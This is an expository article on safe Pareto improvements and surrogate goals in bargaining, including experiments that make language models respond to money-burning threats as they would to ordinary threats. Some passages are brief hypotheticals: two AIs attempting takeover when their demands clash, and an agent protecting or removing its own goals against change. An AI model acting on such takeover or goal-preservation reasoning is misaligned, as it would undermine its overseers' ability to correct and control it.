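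Larger random games also tend to have fewer dominated actions, which is partly why the researchers stopped at 9 × 9. A negotiator's worst options may be easier to rule out than those in a random game, which would make SPIs more common in practice. The estimated gains are also rough, because real players won't treat every remaining outcome as equally likely.

### Comparing games that are not copies

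Most of these SPIs require the new game to be a rescaled copy of the old one once dominated actions are removed. Other assumptions about how people play could justify other comparisons. Oesterheld and Conitzer explored this in 2025 using a binary constraint structure. Each game is a variable whose possible values are its outcomes. Each assumption is a constraint on two games, listing which outcomes of one are compatible with which outcomes of the other. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every combination that satisfies all the constraints.

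They give an example of a constraint between games that aren't copies:

| | Both choose H | Only player 1 chooses H | Only player 2 chooses H | Both choose L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |
| Second game | 9, 8 | 1, 3 | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

In both games, the players do best if both choose H, but L is safer. Every change in a player's payoffs from the first game to the second makes H more attractive or L less attractive. So it is reasonable to assume that anyone who would choose H in the first game would also choose it in the second, while someone who would choose L in the first might choose either in the second.

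With a finite list of games and arbitrary constraints, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single combination of outcomes that fits the constraints and makes someone worse off refutes a claimed improvement, but no known method can always show quickly that no such combination exists. A computer can quickly derive new constraints by following a chain from one game to the next or by combining two constraints on the same pair of games, but these rules can miss improvements.

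Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the rules find every safe improvement if the constraints are max-closed. Constraints are max-closed if you can rank each game's outcomes so that whenever a constraint allows outcome x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, it also allows the higher-ranked of x₁ and x₂ with the higher-ranked of y₁ and y₂. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences.

The two assumptions behind the Demand Game's SPI and the one about H and L are all max-closed. So is the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises whenever the game has one, though Oesterheld and Conitzer find this doubtful in games with several equilibria. The hard cases in their proof rely on more specific beliefs, such as that players who settle on one equilibrium in the first game will settle on a particular one in the second. The payoffs alone give no reason to believe this, but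 the players' history or the names of their options might.

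## Can a threat be redirected to something the target does not value?

In the Demand Game, war becomes harmless only if both parliaments change their delegates' instructions. Someone who faces a threat can sometimes make a similar change alone.

Suppose Alice demands $60 from Bob, who runs a small business, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business if he refuses. The advertisements would cost him $500. Bob may refuse because he thinks she is bluffing. If she isn't, both end up worse off than if she had kept her money.

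Bob leaves such decisions to an agent, perhaps an AI system that handles his finances. He makes the agent care whether Alice burns her own money, although Bob himself doesn't. The agent now takes a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on the advertisements. If Alice threatens to burn $100 and the agent gives in, she still gets her $60. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

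Bob has given his agent a surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what Bob values. A threat to burn money is then a surrogate threat. Carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off but doesn't harm Bob's original goals.

Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, an overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he then worked. Baumann named it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. His example is a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so others can extort money from her with death threats. She gives herself a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She now tries to maximise U + V, where U measures how well an outcome meets her original goals and V measures the new concern. The hope is that the next extortionist will threaten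 to make the sphere instead of threatening her life.

People can't easily change what they want in this way, and Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for advanced AI systems. He mentions a possible but debatable human example, the anger people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book.

### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

Suppose Bob's agent gives in to Alice's threat 80 percent of the time, and she always carries out the threat when the agent refuses. If she threatens to run the advertisements, she expects to gain 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $28, and Bob expects to lose 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 500 = $148. If she threatens to burn the money and the agent responds the same way, she still expects to gain $28, but Bob expects to lose only $48.

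This result does not depend on the 80 percent figure. However often the agent gives in, the switch saves Bob $500 whenever Alice carries out her threat and changes nothing else. It is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, provided that Alice demands the same amount as before and the agent is just as likely to give in.

But Alice gains nothing by switching, so she may not bother. Bob can give her a reason by making his agent slightly more willing to concede to the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni defines the behaviour he needs as concession equivalence. An agent's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is equally likely to concede to

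- a surrogate threat, and
- an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out.

When α is slightly above 1, DiGiovanni calls the policy simply concession-equivalent. If α is 1.05, Bob's agent takes a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $105 on advertisements. Alice can then get her 80 percent chance of success by threatening to burn about $95. She expects about $29 instead of $28, so she should switch.

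The threatener needs a larger incentive if she doubts that the agent cares about burnt money. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it doesn't care and would therefore ignore every surrogate threat. She then prefers to threaten to burn $100 only if an agent that does care gives in slightly more than 84 percent of the time. If Bob's agent gives in 85 percent of the time, he expects to lose $51, which is a little more than $48 but still far less than $148. DiGiovanni suggests using a higher α to compensate the threatener for this risk.

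Because surrogate threats are slightly less burdensome for Alice, she may also raise her demand a little, so DiGiovanni calls the surrogate goal an approximate safe Pareto improvement. He also points out that the agent only has to respond to the two kinds of threat in the right way, without changing its preferences more generally.

### Why not simply refuse?

Bob could instead have his agent refuse every demand. If Alice is certain that it will, she has no reason to threaten him, and he loses nothing. The next table compares the possibilities:

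| Bob's agent | What Alice does | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to 80% of threats, no surrogate goal | Threatens advertisements | $28 | $148 |
| Takes both threats equally seriously | Threatens to burn $100 | $28 | $48 |
| Takes the surrogate threat slightly more seriously (α = 1.05) | Threatens to burn $95 | $29 | $48 |
| Never gives in | Makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
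| Never gives in | Runs the advertisements | −$100 | $500 |

Never yielding is the best of these policies for Bob if it always works. But Alice may not believe he will stick to it, she may have committed to her threat before she heard of it, or she may want other people to see that she keeps her word. If she is more than 9.6 percent likely to run the advertisements anyway, Bob expects to lose more than the $48 he would lose with a surrogate goal.

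Baumann adds that a policy of refusal leaves threateners worse off, so they may punish it to discourage others from adopting it. When Bob is deciding on such a policy, he hasn't yet given his agent a surrogate goal, so threateners can deter him only by threatening something he really values. A surrogate goal should avoid this danger if it leaves threats exactly as profitable as before, a property Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. Making threats more profitable would also be a mistake, since it would invite more of them.

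Bob still pays Alice $60 in four cases out of five. A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, and it may leave an extortionist richer and more powerful. Baumann claims only that it can prevent the worst outcomes, and he suggests combining it with other defences. The arrangement also assumes that Bob won't bargain harder once he has less to fear.

### Matching the cost of the original threat

Money makes a convenient surrogate because Alice can burn exactly as much as she would have spent. But the advertisements may cost her less than their price. If she competes with Bob, $100 of advertisements might win her $30 worth of his customers, so running them would cost her only $70 overall. She would then have no reason to threaten to burn $100 instead, unless this made the agent more likely to give in.

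Baumann notes that death threats are illegal but threats to make a platinum sphere are not, so the sphere may instead be the more attractive threat and encourage extortion. The cost of making the sphere could also change if better mining made platinum cheap or other uses made it scarce. He therefore suggests choosing a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each set of circumstances, instead of a fixed surrogate.

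An agent could even declare that it cares about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it had worked out all the details. But threateners can't target a goal they can't identify, so they might go back to threatening the original one.

Suppose Bob knows only that the advertisements would cost Alice either $70 or $100. To get her to threaten to burn money instead in both cases, his agent has to take a threat to burn $70 as seriously as a threat to run the advertisements. This protects Bob from the advertisements, but if they would actually cost $100, Alice now saves $30 each time she has to carry out a threat. Her expected gain rises from $28 to $34, which gives her more reason to threaten him.

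Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies a real trade-off between deflecting threats and keeping one's bargaining position. Without private information, the concession to the threatener could be arbitrarily small. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a case in which only the threatener knows how much each threat would harm her, for example through damage to her reputation or the reactions of third parties. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) considers a different case, in which both sides have uncertain estimates and each knows how uncertain the other's are. Baumann finds that here, too, it is hard to keep threats equally profitable while making sure that they target the surrogate.

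### Can a language model treat two threats alike?

In April 2026, researchers published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would have responded to an ordinary threat.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy an expensive entry in its directory. Each scenario has three versions:

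- In the default threat, ScamCo will pay to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if David refuses.
- In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of its own money.
- In the pointless threat, it will waste the money on something that matters to neither side. A typical example is baking pineapple pizzas.

A model that gave in to every threat, whatever its content, would treat default and surrogate threats alike. The pointless threats help detect such a model, because it would give in to those too.

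The researchers also had to shape the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the two responses match automatically. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. In the final instructions, the researchers therefore told the models to ignore silly or empty threats and give in to highly effective ones. The experiments measure how well each method copies this instructed behaviour to a new kind of threat, not how language models naturally respond to extortion.

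#### Four methods

The simplest method is to prompt the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 as equivalent to the threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to change nothing else about its behaviour.

The second method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. The researchers took responses to default threats and trained the model to respond in the same way to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it to keep its usual responses to default threats and to ignore pointless threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.

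In the three-step method, the model first checks whether the text contains a coercive threat by someone to burn their own banknotes. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then uses its normal instructions to decide how to respond to the rewritten text. For example, if ScamCo threatens to burn money, the final step might deal with a company that threatens to spread rumours. That step needs no surrogate goal, because the rewritten threat is aimed at something David already values.

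The fourth method works the same way but uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting. The researchers trained it on 71 scenarios and tested it on the other 30.

#### Measuring the match

For each scenario s, let pₛ be the probability that the original model gives in to the default threat and qₛ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of (qₛ − pₛ)² over all scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

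The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses, so chance alone could make two identical policies look different. If both probabilities were exactly 50 percent, the squared difference between the two estimates would average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. They subtracted an estimate of this noise. The corrected figure is right on average but can be negative when the true error is very small.

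#### Results

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The methods also differed in their side effects:

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and default threats | Poor | Best | Close second |
| Responses to default threats | Noticeably changed | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
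| Resistance to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat | Just over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | Sometimes much lower | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The researchers worried that an agent with this surrogate goal might waste effort preventing fires that have nothing to do with extortion, for instance by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. So they wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody makes a threat but real money might burn, by accident in 950 and on purpose in 266. The percentages in the table show roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money. The researchers thought changes of more than 10 percent would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

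They tested general ability with questions on many academic subjects (MMLU), mathematics problems (MATH) and programming tasks (HumanEval). With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more questions, while GPT-4, a similar model, did as well as before. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

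Another test asked the models whether they agreed with statements expressing traits such as narcissism or a desire for power. None of the methods changed the answers much, although the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more often. This is weak evidence that the models' attitudes stayed the same, because the researchers could use only the 197 of 2,200 statements that every model answered under every method, and 45 of those concerned deference to experts.

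The researchers favour the three-step method because it matches the responses almost as well as fine-tuning does and interferes less with other behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning worked better when a model was trained on its own responses than on those of GPT-4, a stronger model.

#### What the models limit

The researchers did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, in April 2024. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are far behind the leading models of 2026, so the exact error rates may not apply to current systems. A newer model might follow the simple prompt much more reliably, but nobody can tell from these tests.

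Fine-tuning's narrow lead over the three-step method is also uncertain. GPT-3.5 is the only model on which the researchers tried both, and it often refused to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method produced valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The three-step method's advantage over the simple prompt is better supported because it appeared in several models.

Even a close match may fail to redirect a threat. In Alice's case, each percentage point in the agent's chance of giving in is worth $1.60 to her. If the agent gives in to surrogate threats 77 percent of the time instead of 80, she loses $4.80 by switching and will prefer the advertisements. At 83 percent, she gains $4.80 and will switch. Both cases score equally badly on the error measure. An agent whose responses vary by a few points would have to err towards conceding to surrogate threats, and so pay threateners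 a little more.

The scenarios in the experiments fixed the threat in advance, so no threatener chose between the two kinds. The results show that simple methods can make a model respond fairly similarly to both kinds of threat, but they don't show that a real extortionist would notice this or change targets. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

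This would also help in cases with no obvious matching response. Bob might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party who has no reason to care about burnt money.

### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

If Alice did not know about the surrogate goal, or thought it was a trick, she would threaten the advertisements as usual. Bob's agent still cares about the business, so it would respond as it always had, and Bob would be no worse off than without a surrogate goal.

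A threatener could also target the surrogate goal and the original goal at once. Baumann warns that making an agent care more about the surrogate doesn't prevent this, because a threatener may want to make the threat as large as possible. The two goals should at least be unrelated. If someone who fears for her life adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a single death threat targets both. Baumann also recommends a surrogate goal that lets threats against it grow without limit. If the target hates larger spheres more than smaller ones, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

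Threats that put pressure on several people are harder to redirect. Suppose a woman's relatives also want her to live, and each family member adopts a different surrogate goal. An extortionist may then prefer to threaten her life, because that frightens the whole family, while a threat to make her platinum sphere frightens only her.

The relatives could all adopt the same surrogate. But people whose original goals only partly overlap may not want to share one, because they would then have to respond to threats meant for someone else. Baumann proposes giving similar goals similar surrogates and different goals different ones. It is unclear how a large number of agents would agree on this matching, since the choice of surrogates is arbitrary. Some agents might also prefer to depart from it, because a rare surrogate may attract fewer threats, and powerful agents who share a common one may be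 able to stop others from threatening it.

### Caring about the surrogate without wasting effort on it

When no one is threatening him, Bob doesn't want his agent to spend anything on preventing people from burning money. Baumann's sphere is so specific that it would almost never appear by chance, so the woman in his example can otherwise live as before.

Alternatively, the surrogate goal could apply only once someone makes a threat. The agent would then be indifferent to spheres that people make for other reasons. But it would need to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. "Pay me $60 or I won't mend your roof" has much the same form as Alice's demand, but it is an offer to do a job. The first step of the three-step method has the same problem, although threats to burn banknotes are easier to recognise than most.

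An agent that never acts on its surrogate goal may also have trouble convincing others that the goal is real. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that we often judge what others value by watching what they do. Someone who regularly avoids danger evidently wants to live, but someone who has never done anything about platinum spheres gives no sign of fearing them. The agent could devote some resources to its surrogate goal to make it believable, but those resources would be wasted.

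If Bob changes his agent before telling Alice, the agent will already dread threats to burn money and so have a reason to hide this from her. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it.

Pretending to have a surrogate goal looks even better for Bob at first. Alice would threaten to burn her own money, the agent would ignore her, and Bob would lose nothing. But once she realised the goal was fake, she would return to the advertisements.

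AI systems may have an advantage here, because others might be able to inspect an agent or simulate it accurately. Developers could also build in the surrogate goal from the start, so the agent would not have to prove that its goals had changed later. With the three-step method, Alice could in principle read the agent's instructions for rewriting her threat, which may be easier than finding a goal inside a trained model. She would still need to know that the agent she is dealing with follows these instructions.

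### Would an agent keep its surrogate goal?

Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that an agent might not want to keep the surrogate goal. Once the agent cares about preventing platinum spheres, a threat to make one is as frightening as the old threats. The agent then has the same reason to protect this goal by adopting another surrogate, which would need protecting in turn. It might also remove the goal so that nobody could use it to threaten the agent.

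Baumann replies that the agent could commit to its new goals, perhaps by caring about keeping them for their own sake. A complete ban on changing its goals might be too strict, since the agent could later discover another good reason to change them. He thinks an updateless agent would avoid the problem. It can take threats against the sphere seriously if that is the best policy for its original goals, without changing those goals.

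A more ambitious version would make the surrogate something that Bob likes. His agent could treat a donation to his favourite charity as a disaster, so that Alice would threaten to give the charity $100. If she carried out the threat, Bob would be pleased. But the goal would have to stay dormant until someone made a threat, because otherwise the agent would also try to stop ordinary donations to the charity. Baumann considers this version especially fragile, though it could turn the worst outcomes of threats into very good ones.

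## Why might an agent refuse an improvement for fear of exploitation?

Safe Pareto improvements such as Bob's surrogate goal can backfire if agents make larger demands once a clash would do less harm. An agent that foresees this may prefer to leave the conflict as dangerous as it was.

### How a milder conflict can lead to a larger demand

The Costly War game illustrates this with invented probabilities. Aliceland demands 50. If Bobbesia demands 80, Aliceland accepts the remaining 20 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3, the countries fight and each gets −50. Bobbesia knows these odds. It gets 50 by demanding 50, and an expected 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 = 41 by demanding 80, so it demands 50 and there is no war.

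Now suppose the countries agree that a clash will lead to a fallback worth 0 to each instead of a war. The table gives Aliceland's expected payoff, then Bobbesia's:

| Bobbesia's demand | A clash means war | A clash means the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 80 | −1, 41 | 14, 56 |

The fallback makes neither row worse for either country, so it is an SPI as long as Bobbesia's demand doesn't change. But Bobbesia now expects 56 from demanding 80 and only 50 from demanding 50, so it raises its demand. Aliceland's payoff drops from 50 to 14. The countries' total also falls, from 100 to 70, because their demands now clash 30 percent of the time.

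Making the fallback better or worse doesn't remove the problem. If the countries settled a clash with a lottery for the territory, worth 50 to each on average, Bobbesia would expect 71 from demanding 80, and Aliceland would still expect only 29. Bobbesia raises its demand whenever the fallback is worth more than −20. If it is worth less, Bobbesia keeps demanding 50 and the countries never need the fallback.

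Aliceland could respond by giving way less often. With a fallback worth 0, Bobbesia would go back to demanding 50 if Aliceland gave way less than 62.5 percent of the time. But Bobbesia would have to know about this change before it chose its demand.

Baumann uses the Nash solution to show a related effect in extortion. Suppose a threat would cost the target T and the threatener C if the threatener carried it out, and let k, between 0 and 1, measure how credible it is. Without a deal, the target expects −kT and the threatener −kC. If the target pays R, the Nash solution maximises

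(kT − R)(kC + R),

which gives R = k(T − C)/2. The payment therefore rises as C falls, because a threatener with less to lose can hold out for more.

Alice's advertisements would cost her $100 and Bob $500, so the formula gives her original demand as $60 if k is 0.3. If Bob's agent takes a threat to burn $95 as seriously as the threat to advertise, the payment rises to $60.75. If she has to burn only $70, it rises to $64.50. Baumann admits that what the two sides should expect without a deal is debatable, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact amounts. The extra payments are tiny compared with the $500 Bob would lose from the advertisements.

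### Counterparts who join and counterparts who refuse

An agent willing to take part in an SPI faces two risks, which DiGiovanni treats separately. Counterparts who join the SPI may bargain harder, as Bobbesia did, and so may counterparts who refuse to join.

Agents who accept a fallback have a motive to demand more, since conflict would now harm them less. Aliceland can try to protect itself by accepting the fallback only if Bobbesia demands no more than it would have without the fallback.

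A counterpart that refuses the fallback doesn't have this motive, because a clash still means war for it. But it may take Aliceland's willingness to accept the fallback as a sign of weakness. Suppose Bobbesia rejects the fallback but concludes from this willingness that Aliceland will give way to a demand of 80 with probability 0.8. Bobbesia then expects 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 50 = 54, so it demands 80. If the true probability is still 0.7, Aliceland's expected payoff is −1, even worse than the 14 it got when Bobbesia joined. Aliceland can't prevent this by attaching conditions to the fallback, because Bobbesia doesn't want the fallback.

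### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a type of program that deals with the first of these dangers, harder bargaining by those who join. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which bargains as the player would have bargained without an SPI. It also contains a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome of the game another outcome that is at least as good for everyone. For at least one outcome, the replacement has to be better for somebody. With two players, the program works like this:

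```
Read the other player's program.

If it is not a renegotiation program:
    run this program's default against it.

If it is a renegotiation program:
    work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
    Find the replacement that each program proposes for that outcome.
    If both propose the same replacement:
        play this player's part in it.
    Otherwise:
        do what this program's default would have done.
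```

In the Scheduling Game, the players submitted "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" and both got 0. Suppose each player instead keeps their original program as the default inside a renegotiation program, with a function that replaces every mismatch with a meeting in slot 3. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program and computes that the defaults would name slots 1 and 2. Both propose slot 3, so both name it, and each player gets 1. If player 2's function had proposed slot 2 instead, the proposals would have differed and the players would have failed to meet, as before. The next section covers such disagreements.

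The replacement doesn't have to be fair, or even peaceful. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both add a proposal to their programs that, if their demands clash, each will try to take over without using such a device. The AIs make the same demands as before and still fight, but neither destroys everything. The two countries in the Costly War game could similarly propose a simulated war and agree to honour its result.

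Proposition 1 in the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues says that you get an SPI if you take whatever programs the players would have submitted and put each one inside a renegotiation program, using the same function rn for everybody. The proof takes one line. If the original programs p lead to the outcome a(p), the new ones lead to rn(a(p)), and by the definition of rn,

uᵢ(rn(a(p))) ≥ uᵢ(a(p)) for every player i.

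This works for any original programs that eventually stop and return an action. The SPI in the Demand Game relied on the assumption that delegates play matching games in matching ways, because nobody could observe what they would have done in the original game. Renegotiation programs can compute this from the code.

The design also prevents a default from exploiting the other player's willingness to renegotiate. When both players submit renegotiation programs, each default receives only the other default as input, so it can't raise its demands in response to the other player's agreement to a fallback.

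### Would a player choose to renegotiate?

Proposition 1 shows that the players are at least as well off if they all switch to renegotiation programs. But each player decides alone whether to switch, without knowing what the others will submit. Proposition 2 addresses this decision.

Suppose that at least one player's program in a subjective equilibrium doesn't renegotiate, and that the players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. According to the proposition, if every player with such a program puts it inside a renegotiation program, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs. This holds for any choice of renegotiation functions, so no player expects to lose by switching.

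To see why, suppose player 1 is thinking about switching. Player 2 might submit one of three kinds of program:

- **A program that doesn't renegotiate.** Player 1's new program runs its default, so player 1 gets the same payoff as before if player 2's program responds to the new program as it would have responded to the old one.
- **A renegotiation program that proposes a different replacement.** Both programs do what their defaults would have done against each other. Player 1 again gets the same payoff, provided that the old program would have treated player 2's renegotiation program in the same way as the default inside it.
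- **A renegotiation program that proposes the same replacement.** Player 1 gets at least as much as from the clash of defaults, which is what the old program would have got under the same proviso.

Player 1 does at least as well in every case, so it doesn't matter how likely each case is. The provisos make up the no-punishment assumption, which is that if two programs don't end up renegotiating, each responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default inside it.

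Even then, player 1 has a reason to switch only if the players might agree on a replacement that is better for player 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players who expect the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate, because players plausibly prefer more opportunities to coordinate.

#### What the design guarantees and what it leaves to the assumption

The Scheduling Game shows why the assumption matters. Player 1 originally planned to submit "always slot 1". Player 2 planned to submit the conditional program, which names slot 1 if the other program is exactly "always slot 1" and otherwise names slot 2. The players would have met in slot 1, with payoffs (3, 1).

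Now player 1 puts "always slot 1" inside a renegotiation program. If player 2 does the same with the conditional program, the conditional program receives only player 1's default as input. It finds the text it checks for and names slot 1, so the payoffs are still (3, 1).

But suppose player 2 submits the conditional program on its own. That program reads all of player 1's program, finds that it is no longer exactly "always slot 1", and names slot 2. Player 1's program runs its default and names slot 1, so both players get 0. Player 1 has lost 3 by being willing to renegotiate. The design protects player 1 only when player 2 joins, so player 1 must rely on the no-punishment assumption in case player 2 refuses.

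Player 2 didn't intend to punish anyone and also ends up worse off, getting 0 instead of 1. A sensible player 2 would therefore write a program that checks how player 1's program behaves instead of comparing its text. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that players would respond differently to two programs that treat them identically.

DiGiovanni gives another argument for the assumption. Suppose Aliceland offers a fallback only to countries that don't bargain harder against users of SPIs. If Bobbesia bargains harder, it loses the fallback that made harder bargaining attractive. This argument is convincing if Bobbesia wants the fallback, but less so if Bobbesia was going to refuse anyway, because then it has nothing to lose.

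### Demands chosen with the fallback in mind

Although a renegotiation program can't make its default more demanding, a player could write a more demanding default because it expects to renegotiate. Bobbesia, for example, could write "demand 80" as its default. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where people may take more risks once they have insurance.

Suppose the countries choose their programs simultaneously, and Bobbesia thinks Aliceland will accept the fallback with probability r. Demanding 80 is then worth

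0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 50 = 41 + 15r

to Bobbesia. This is more than 50 if r is above 0.6. If Bobbesia thinks Aliceland is 90 percent likely to accept, it expects 54.5 from demanding 80 and does so.

Aliceland now gets 14 if it accepts the fallback and −1 if it doesn't, so it should accept. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which compares accepting with refusing while holding Bobbesia's choice of program fixed. But Aliceland would have got 50 if neither country had known about the fallback.

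An agent may therefore want some assurance about how its counterpart sets its demands. DiGiovanni suggests two conditions that it could insist on:

- **Participation independence:** the counterpart's demands are the same as if the agent had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the counterpart's demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the agent would not take part.

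DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50 percent if it had known that the other side would refuse. Bobbesia behaves in the same way:

| | Other side joins | Other side refuses unexpectedly | Agent knew of the refusal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiovanni's agent demands | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Bobbesia demands | 80 | 80 | 50 |

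Both agents satisfy participation independence, because an unexpected refusal doesn't change their demands, but they violate foreknowledge independence, because they would have demanded less if they had known about the refusal in advance.

Let pᵢ be the default program that agent i chooses, pᵢᴾ the program it would have chosen if the others had not joined, and pᵢꟳ the program it would have chosen if it had believed that they would not join. Participation independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᴾ, and foreknowledge independence requires pᵢ = pᵢꟳ. Both also require that the SPI itself leave the default's demands unchanged, as a renegotiation program does. DiGiovanni presents these as working definitions that may need revision.

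#### When the choices are not independent

If the players choose simultaneously, participation independence holds automatically, because Bobbesia can't react to a decision it can't see. If Aliceland publicly commits to the fallback first, Bobbesia may raise its demand in response. Aliceland could protect itself by agreeing to renegotiate only if Bobbesia would have demanded the same amount after a refusal, but it would then have to verify what Bobbesia would have done in a situation that never arose.

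The players' choices can also be correlated even if neither sees the other's. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* therefore requires each agent to believe that its own commitment is almost no evidence of what the others will commit to, or to ignore such evidence. Two copies of the same AI might not meet this condition. If one writes a tougher default because it plans to renegotiate, the other has probably done the same.

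#### Is participation independence enough?

Participation independence ensures that Aliceland's bargaining position is no worse if it joins than if it refuses. This may be all it needs to know to decide whether to join. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important.

One reason for wanting it is the risk of conflict with agents that don't use SPIs. If a developer gives an AI an SPI and the AI raises its demands as a result, it becomes more likely to clash with these agents, and those clashes have no fallback. If Aliceland unexpectedly refuses in the example above, Bobbesia's demand of 80 creates a 30 percent chance of a real war. Without the fallback, Bobbesia would have demanded 50, with no risk of war. So participation independence can be enough to get agents to adopt an SPI, even if they would all have been better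 off without one.

Aliceland could try to enforce foreknowledge independence by denying the fallback to anyone who demands 80. Bobbesia goes back to demanding 50 if it knows about this policy and believes Aliceland will follow it. But the policy is itself a threat, and like any threat it can fail. If Bobbesia demands 80 anyway, Aliceland gets −1 instead of 14, and the countries may fight the war that the fallback should have prevented.

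### The caravan and the bandits

The game theory researcher Vojtěch Kovařík thinks the usual account of SPIs is unrealistic. He says it would be accurate if everyone fixed their policies without suspecting that a fairy would later offer to replace the worst outcomes. In reality, people may know about SPIs when they train, instruct or choose the representatives who bargain for them.

In his example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. The bandits could leave their weapons at home if the caravan promised to respond to an unarmed demand as it would to an armed one. Nothing would get damaged in the commotion, so there would be more to share. But the caravan could also resist unarmed bandits at no cost. The table gives the merchant's payoff first:

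| Merchant's instruction to the caravan | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Both sides gain when the bandits come unarmed, whether the merchant had planned to tell the caravan to give in or to resist. But disarming changes the merchant's best instruction, because the caravan should give in to armed bandits and resist unarmed ones. The bandits do better unarmed whatever the instruction is, so in the only equilibrium they come unarmed and the caravan resists. The bandits then get −1, down from 3 before the SPI was available. If they can commit first and let the merchant see it, they will refuse the SPI and keep their weapons.

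Suppose instead that the bandits are rangers who keep the forest safe and take a share of the goods in return. They can leave to farm, which is worth 1 to them. The forest then becomes dangerous, so the merchant does best to stay at home and gets 0. Without the SPI, it is an equilibrium for the merchant to pay and the rangers to stay, with payoffs (3, 3). With the SPI, the merchant stops paying, the rangers leave and the payoffs fall to (0, 1). The SPI improves the result of every instruction the merchant might have given, but both sides end up worse off because the merchant gives a different instruction.

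This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose there are many merchants and many groups of bandits, and people tend to copy whoever earns the most. Once most bandits come unarmed, merchants who resist earn more, so resistance spreads. In the same way, a company might come to favour AI negotiators that get good results without noticing that aggressive ones now do better because conflict is milder. Inspecting such a negotiator might not reveal the problem, because it may treat real and harmless conflicts exactly alike. But the company might never have chosen it if all conflicts had been real.

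### Can agents act as if there were no fallback?

Oesterheld agrees that this is a problem in some cases. In a remark that DiGiovanni quotes, he imagines handing his resources over to an AI in 20 years. It would be a problem if knowing that he would be using surrogate goals led him to make many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems.

He thinks other cases are easier. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide all its later decisions. If the SPI applies to a single isolated dispute, there may be few earlier decisions to distort. For example, two people who send lawyers to negotiate could sign a contract to pay them only according to the payoffs in the changed game, as the parliaments could with their delegates. The lawyers then have the same incentives as in a real conflict, even if they know a clash is harmless to their clients.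 The clients could still hire more aggressive lawyers than usual, but this is less of a worry if they keep the lawyers they already have.

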